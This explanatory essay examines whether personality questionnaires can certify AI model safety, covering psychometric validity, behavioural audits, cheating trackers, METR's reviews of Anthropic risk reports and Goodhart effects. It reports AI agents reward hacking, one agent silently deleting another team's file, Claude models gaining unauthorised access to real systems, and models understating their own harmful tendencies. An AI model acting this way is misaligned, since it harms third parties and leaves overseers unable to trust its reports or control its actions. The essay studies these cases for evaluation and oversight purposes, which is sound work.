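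In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for running evaluations, but they don't cover how to interpret results or construct new evaluations. Interpretation is the biggest problem for psychological tests of models. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) offers a framework for interpreting results based on psychometrics. For example, a good result on a mathematics benchmark may show that a model can solve the problems on mathematics tests, but the claim that it can reason more broadly needs further evidence. Similarly, an agreeableness score isn't enough to show that a model treats its users well.

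### What developers publish in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested it. Much of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) concerns dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a much narrower subject than a general trait such as honesty.

Since 2025, Anthropic's system cards have included something closer to a personality profile, in the form of automated behavioural audits. One AI model plays the users and sets up situations for the tested model, and another scores the transcripts for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. The scores describe the tested model's conduct in conversation, so they avoid the gap between self-report and behaviour. However, they depend on an AI judge, and Contreras's results suggest that a judge may share the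 tested model's idea of a good assistant.

Anthropic has also used a clinical assessment. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, a psychiatrist assessed the model's personality by talking with it over a series of sessions. Anthropic presented this as part of its work on model welfare, which considers whether a model might have interests that matter morally, and not as evidence that the model would behave safely. Using the assessment as safety evidence would require showing that another psychiatrist would reach a similar conclusion and that the conclusion predicts the model's behavior. Khadangi and colleagues' experiments give a reason for doubt, because changing the therapist's manner was enough to produce or remove high anxiety scores.

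### Direct measurement of conduct

An auditor can test whether a model cheats by giving it tasks and checking what it does. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For reward hacking (cheating to complete a task), it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

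Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A manager can understand why that matters without a theory of personality. Differences between models are also large, unlike those on personality inventories.

Psychometric questions still apply to this kind of test. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary all as cheating. Deleting another team's file, for example, crosses a boundary but might reflect carelessness more than a tendency to cheat. If models that tamper with scores don't also tend to cross boundaries, a single cheating rate combines separate problems, as a badly designed trait score does.

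An average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8 per cent could mean that it cheats in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a company whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would see it cheat constantly. If the cheating were that concentrated, the 8 per cent would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points as an estimate for a wider set of similar scenarios, so a new set of 25 could give a very different rate. Such variation could explain the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large.

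Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't fully check the scenarios behind the published results.

Developers can also search records of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but connected them to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

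Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, including the fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

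The usefulness of records of conduct therefore depends on how well the search finds incidents. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which might overlook the same things as the models it was reviewing. But once the search has found an incident, a person can read the transcript and check what happened, whereas an agreeableness score of 2.1 doesn't point to any event that a person could check.

### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

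Auditors also have to decide whether the evidence as a whole supports a developer's conclusion. For example, outside researchers have publicly reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used the 186-page report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

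The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, none of which is about a personality score. Three of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and that their propensities might change suddenly as they become larger. These two limitations would apply equally to a questionnaire.

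In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

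METR's conclusion does not confirm that the models were well aligned, and the reviewers' reason for it will stop applying if the models become much more capable. An auditor would then need good evidence about how the models tend to behave, which supporters of psychological testing hope to provide. To help, a questionnaire would have to predict rare and serious misconduct, which is harder than predicting the everyday habits that Contreras's instrument mostly failed to predict.

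The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly limited because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during that process. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

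METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about whether evidence was sufficient. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In its review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

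METR had much more access to Anthropic's private information for the November review, but readers could see less of the evidence it relied on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the risk, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

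In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on psychological questionnaires.

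## Limits of test scores as a basis for rules

Suppose a regulator gives 200 models a questionnaire about cautious behaviour and lets developers release only the 100 that score highest. The number of those 100 that also behave more cautiously than the typical model depends on r, the correlation between scores and behaviour.

If scores and behaviour follow a bivariate normal distribution (both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes the relation between them), two randomly chosen models come in the same order on both with probability

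P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from Dunlap's *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (1994). Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If one man is taller than another, the probability that his son is also taller than the other man's son is 63 per cent. A pass mark at the median is right equally often, because P is also the probability that a model with an above-median score behaves better than the median.

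Contreras compared 25 models and found that self-reports correlated with human ratings of behaviour at 0.09 on average. Of the five factors, verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. The last column of the table covers a regulator who wants to stop only the worst models and therefore fails the lowest-scoring tenth.

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order, or correct decisions with a pass mark at the median | Share of the worst-behaved tenth that fails |
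|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 13% |
| 0.40 | 63% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 56% |

At a correlation of 0.09 between test scores and behavior, 53 of the 100 models that pass behave better than the median and 47 behave worse, compared with 50 and 50 if a coin toss decided which models passed. Even at 0.40, nearly three quarters of the worst-behaved tenth would pass.

These figures are rough because they come from only 25 models. The confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 corresponds to between 44 and 75 per cent of pairs ordered correctly. Measurement noise also makes the relation look weaker than it is. Contreras estimated that without this noise the correlation for verbosity would be 0.71, which corresponds to 75 per cent. For the other four factors, the corrected correlations were between −0.18 and 0.26, or 44 to 58 per cent.

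### Precision and accuracy

Contreras's instrument looks much better if one considers only the standard error of its scores, which is

standard error = SD × √(1 − α)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and α is Cronbach's alpha. The guardedness scale has an alpha of 0.936. If its scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 10 × √0.064, or 2.5 points. A model that scores 60 then has a 95 per cent band from 55 to 65.

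That band describes how much the score would vary if the test used other items of the same kind. The uncertainty about behaviour is SD × √(1 − r²), which is far larger. With behaviour on the same scale and a correlation of 0.40 between score and behaviour, a model that scores 60 has an expected behaviour of 54 and a 95 per cent range from 36 to 72. With a correlation of 0.09, the expected value is 51 and the range is 31 to 70. A buyer who read "60 ± 5" on a certificate might conclude that the model is clearly more cautious than average, when its behaviour could easily be below average.

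Regulators should also be careful about demanding a minimum alpha, a measure of reliability. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, an analysis of exams for British physicians, recommends the standard error instead because reliability depends on how much the candidates differ. If developers made their models more alike to meet a rule, the standard deviation of their scores might fall from 10 to 5. If the standard error stayed at 2.5, alpha would fall from 0.94 to 0.75, although the test would be as precise as before.

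### Other configurations and later versions

A score applies to the model version, prompt and settings used in the test, and companies can change all three afterwards. Even turning a model's reasoning on or off can change how it responds. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied whether models can predict their own behaviour. When they showed Claude Sonnet 5 its record on a safety benchmark and asked for a prediction, it refused with reasoning off and answered with reasoning on.

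Evidence from one model may not apply to another. Kocielnik and colleagues found that questions about specific intentions reliably predicted behaviour in a separate conversation for only two of 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (a correlation of 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66). For Qwen 235B, the correlation was 0.72 when the questions and the task shared a conversation and −0.14 when they didn't. A regulator who had validated the questions on Claude 4.5 Haiku would have been wrong to rely on them to predict Qwen's behaviour in a separate conversation.

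An update to a model can change what its test score means. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) attributes a model's self-description to two effects of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It gives the model an inner life that it may claim, such as warmth, and suppresses first-person claims to experiences considered unsafe, which the model still readily attributes to others. Model size was unrelated to the second effect in base models (0.11) but correlated with it at −0.42 after training. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that a different training method could produce a different structure. A new version might therefore get a lower anxiety score only because it has stopped making certain claims about itself.

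Training a model to describe itself accurately can also change the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but they partly described how they had behaved before the training changed them.

A regulator could cancel a score after every change, but then a company would need a new test even if it only edited the greeting in its system prompt. Alternatively, the regulator could specify a range of permitted prompts and use the lowest score a model gets within it. That range would have to be narrow. In the 18-model study, persona prompts moved GPT-4o's scores across almost the whole scale, so nearly every capable model would fail if any prompt were allowed.

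### Scores as targets

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) connects the law with Messick's view that the consequences of using a test are part of its validity. People change what they do because of the test, as when schools teach to it, and this changes what the scores mean.

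*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes when pursuing a target does harm. The score can be written as

score = goal + discrepancy

where the goal is the behaviour the regulator wants and the discrepancy is everything else that affects the score. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, selecting very high scores still finds better models. As extreme discrepancies become more common, selection becomes useless and eventually harmful, because the highest scores then go with worse behaviour. Questionnaires are especially exposed to this. A developer can teach a model the admirable answers to a few hundred items much more cheaply than it can improve the model's conduct in millions of conversations.

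Developers already compete for scores that have no legal force. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions there in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Access to Arena data could also improve a model's results on a related test set by up to 112 per cent. The paper concludes that models were becoming fitted to the Arena more than they were improving in general.

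The best of 27 scores drawn from a normal distribution is typically about 2 standard deviations above the average. If scores and behaviour correlate at 0.40 across the versions, the version with the best score will behave about 0.8 standard deviations better than average. If the correlation is 0.09, the improvement is only 0.18 standard deviations, so the published score would exaggerate the improvement elevenfold.

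Employers who use personality tests have a similar problem. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a review estimating that roughly 30 per cent of job applicants fake their answers. Some adjust their honest answers, while others describe the ideal candidate. Faking changes the ranking of applicants and strengthens the correlations between items. On a ten-item test, raising the average correlation between items from 0.2 to 0.4 increases alpha from 0.71 to 0.87, so the test can look more reliable as it becomes less valid. *Testing personality in student selection* (2025) also found faking among university applicants, particularly on emotional stability.

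Faking doesn't necessarily make a test useless for hiring. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, cite a meta-analysis which found that faking did not affect how well applicants' self-reports predicted outcomes. They attribute this to the cognitive ability applicants need to work out the ideal profile. An employer may be happy to select for that ability, but having it doesn't make an AI model safer.

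Asking for a choice between statements, as Okada and colleagues did with models, can also help limit faking. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* found that faking had little effect on people's answers in this format. The main exception was job applicants' conscientiousness scores, which rose by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. The format may not withstand deliberate training, because a developer could train a model on thousands of such choices.

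### Items, norms and pass marks

A rule about agreeableness also has to specify the test items, because the choice of items can change which of two models scores higher. Jacobs regards such choices as hidden governance decisions. One of Jacobs's examples is a hiring tool that uses past salary to measure an employee's quality, and so builds existing pay gaps by sex and race into the definition of quality.

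Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels at which somebody makes such a choice. For a rule against manipulative chatbots, they might be:

- the background concept, which is the broad and disputed idea of manipulation
- the systematized concept, an exact definition such as making false statements to change what a user buys
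- the instrument, perhaps 500 sales conversations with instructions for raters
- the measurements, which are the raters' labels

Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. A regulator who adopted an agreeableness questionnaire as a safety test would do the same. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) notes that the political scientists Adcock and Collier criticised their own field for similar neglect two decades earlier.

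Human norms, the typical scores of a reference group of people, can't define a dangerous score for a model. They might show that a model rates itself as less agreeable than 95 per cent of people do, but that is no reason to think the model is dangerous. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), the source of the IPIP-NEO's items, publishes no norms even for people. Its *Information about Norms and Data Sets* calls most norms misleading and recommends comparing individuals with their own group. For a model, that group would be other models, and the comparison would show only whether the model is unusual.

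Norms can also go out of date. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* (Uttl and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 204 Canadian students to a clinical questionnaire that psychologists use in child custody and employment cases. The students' average anxiety score was 67, compared with 50 in the American norms, which are about 35 years old. The standard error was only 2.7 points, so individual scores looked precise. Some of the rise may reflect a real increase in anxiety, but it is misleading to label a score "elevated" when it is average for students.

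About 95 per cent of the students had an elevated score on at least one of the 22 scales, partly because there were so many scales. Even with correct norms, about 16 per cent of people would exceed the limit on any one scale, and if the scales were unrelated, 98 per cent would exceed it on at least one. A rule for AI models with a separate pass mark for each of the Big Five traits would have the same problem. If 90 per cent of acceptable models met each mark and the scores were unrelated, 41 per cent of acceptable models would fail at least one.

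Examiners often base a pass mark on what a barely competent candidate could do. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are ‘Deployment Ready’ Using Standard Setting* describes a panel that estimated how many barely competent health workers would answer each kind of question correctly. The panel calculated a pass mark from these estimates, then lowered it by one standard error because some workers who narrowly failed might be safe with extra supervision. *Psychometrics for physicians* says that professional standards require documentation of the method and the judges' qualifications.

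A panel would probably struggle to decide how a minimally acceptable chatbot should answer a personality-test item such as "I am the life of the party", because safety doesn't require any particular answer. It could more easily decide how often such a chatbot may encourage self-harm or invent a medical fact, but it would then need to measure those behaviours.

### False assurance and false alarms

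A model's statement that it would not do something harmful offers little reassurance. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how often they, and capable AI agents in general, would behave in certain ways. On six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for agents in general. On PropensityBench, a test of dangerous tendencies, the models understated their own measured rates by 42 points.

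Models' answers about themselves also contained little information specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model could predict the situations in which it would misbehave most. Its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.04, or 0.24 if it saw the exact test questions. When it saw the questions but was asked about AI agents in general, its predictions were about as accurate (0.28). The average measured behaviour of other models was the best predictor (0.53). A regulator who couldn't test a model directly might therefore learn more from tests of similar models than from asking the model about itself.

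A model can meet a score limit on a balanced inventory without responding to the content of the items. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item of the personality inventory. On a balanced test such a model scores 3 for every trait, so a rule that rejected only models with a neuroticism score above 3.5 would pass all five.

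A test can also miss a danger because nobody wrote questions about it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication. The paper argues that weak validity, a scientific problem in academic comparisons, becomes a governance failure when tests are used for safety certification. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system approved for its high score may have very different abilities and risks from those the score suggests.

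False alarms also do harm. A rule that required at least average self-reported caution would reject Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, although people in Contreras's study rated both models' replies as more guarded than average. Their developers might then train them to refuse more requests, which would make them less useful without correcting a real fault.

### Requiring validation of every evaluation

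Many of these limits also apply to direct tests of behaviour. Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark that measures cheating, and the benchmark's results depend on the prompt and the model version. A supporter of psychological testing could therefore argue that regulators should require the same evidence for every evaluation, through a validation procedure like the one in the 18-model study, instead of excluding psychological tests. Narrow questionnaires might sometimes meet that standard. For honesty about confidence, Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between questionnaire answers and behaviour on the task, even when the two were in separate conversations.

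*Who judges the judges?* (2026) gives an example of such a requirement for AI judges that check whether a chatbot's replies comply with regulations. A judge that approves every reply is perfectly reliable but never detects a violation. The paper therefore tests judges on 49 annotated examples, based on sources such as decisions of the French data protection authority. This gives only about ten examples for each of the five criteria. A judge that got nine out of ten right could have a true accuracy between about 60 and 98 per cent, so a regulator would need a larger set.

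The argument is a good reason to regulate the evidence behind a score. It gives less support to existing personality inventories, because researchers who compared them with models' behaviour mostly found little relation. Auditors also have less to prove with tests of conduct, because they have already observed the behaviour and mainly have to show that it would be similar in other conversations.

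### Uses that need less evidence

A developer could give a questionnaire to each new version of a system and test it more closely whenever its answers differ from the old version's. This only requires steady scores, because errors shared by both versions cancel out. To tell real changes from the effects of wording, the developer has to test the same version repeatedly with varied wording. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the difference between two single tests has a standard error of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21, and a change has to exceed about twice that, 0.42 points, to stand out from this variation. Averaging 20 tests of each version lowers the threshold to about 0.09.

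The developer would also need records from earlier updates to see how often the alarm coincided with a change in behaviour and how often it missed one. New training might change only how the model describes itself, which would cause a false alarm, or only how it behaves, which wouldn't trigger the alarm. Until those records exist, an unchanged score shouldn't replace any other safety test.

A company could also use a questionnaire to check whether a model is receiving its persona prompt. If a software fault removed the prompt for an extremely reserved character, the model would probably stop describing itself that way. The company can easily validate this check by removing the prompt on purpose and seeing whether the score changes.

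The check wouldn't show that the persona affects behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 different personas, self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75 per cent of model-task combinations. But in the nine models whose answers had not reliably predicted behaviour across conversations, the answers still didn't do so with personas, and the average correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that wants to advertise a patient tutor would need people to rate the tutor's conversations without knowing which prompt it had.

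A regulator could require developers to disclose scores without setting a pass mark. Readers would need the items, prompts, settings and margins of error. The regulator would also need evidence that the scores help buyers, for example from an experiment testing whether buyers who see the scores predict the models' behavior better than buyers who don't. Jacobs warns that calling a system "fair" by a narrow definition can do harm, because people may expect much more from the word. The label "agreeable" could mislead buyers in the same way. Developers would also still have a reason to train for the test, since buyers could rank models by their scores, as they do on Chatbot Arena.
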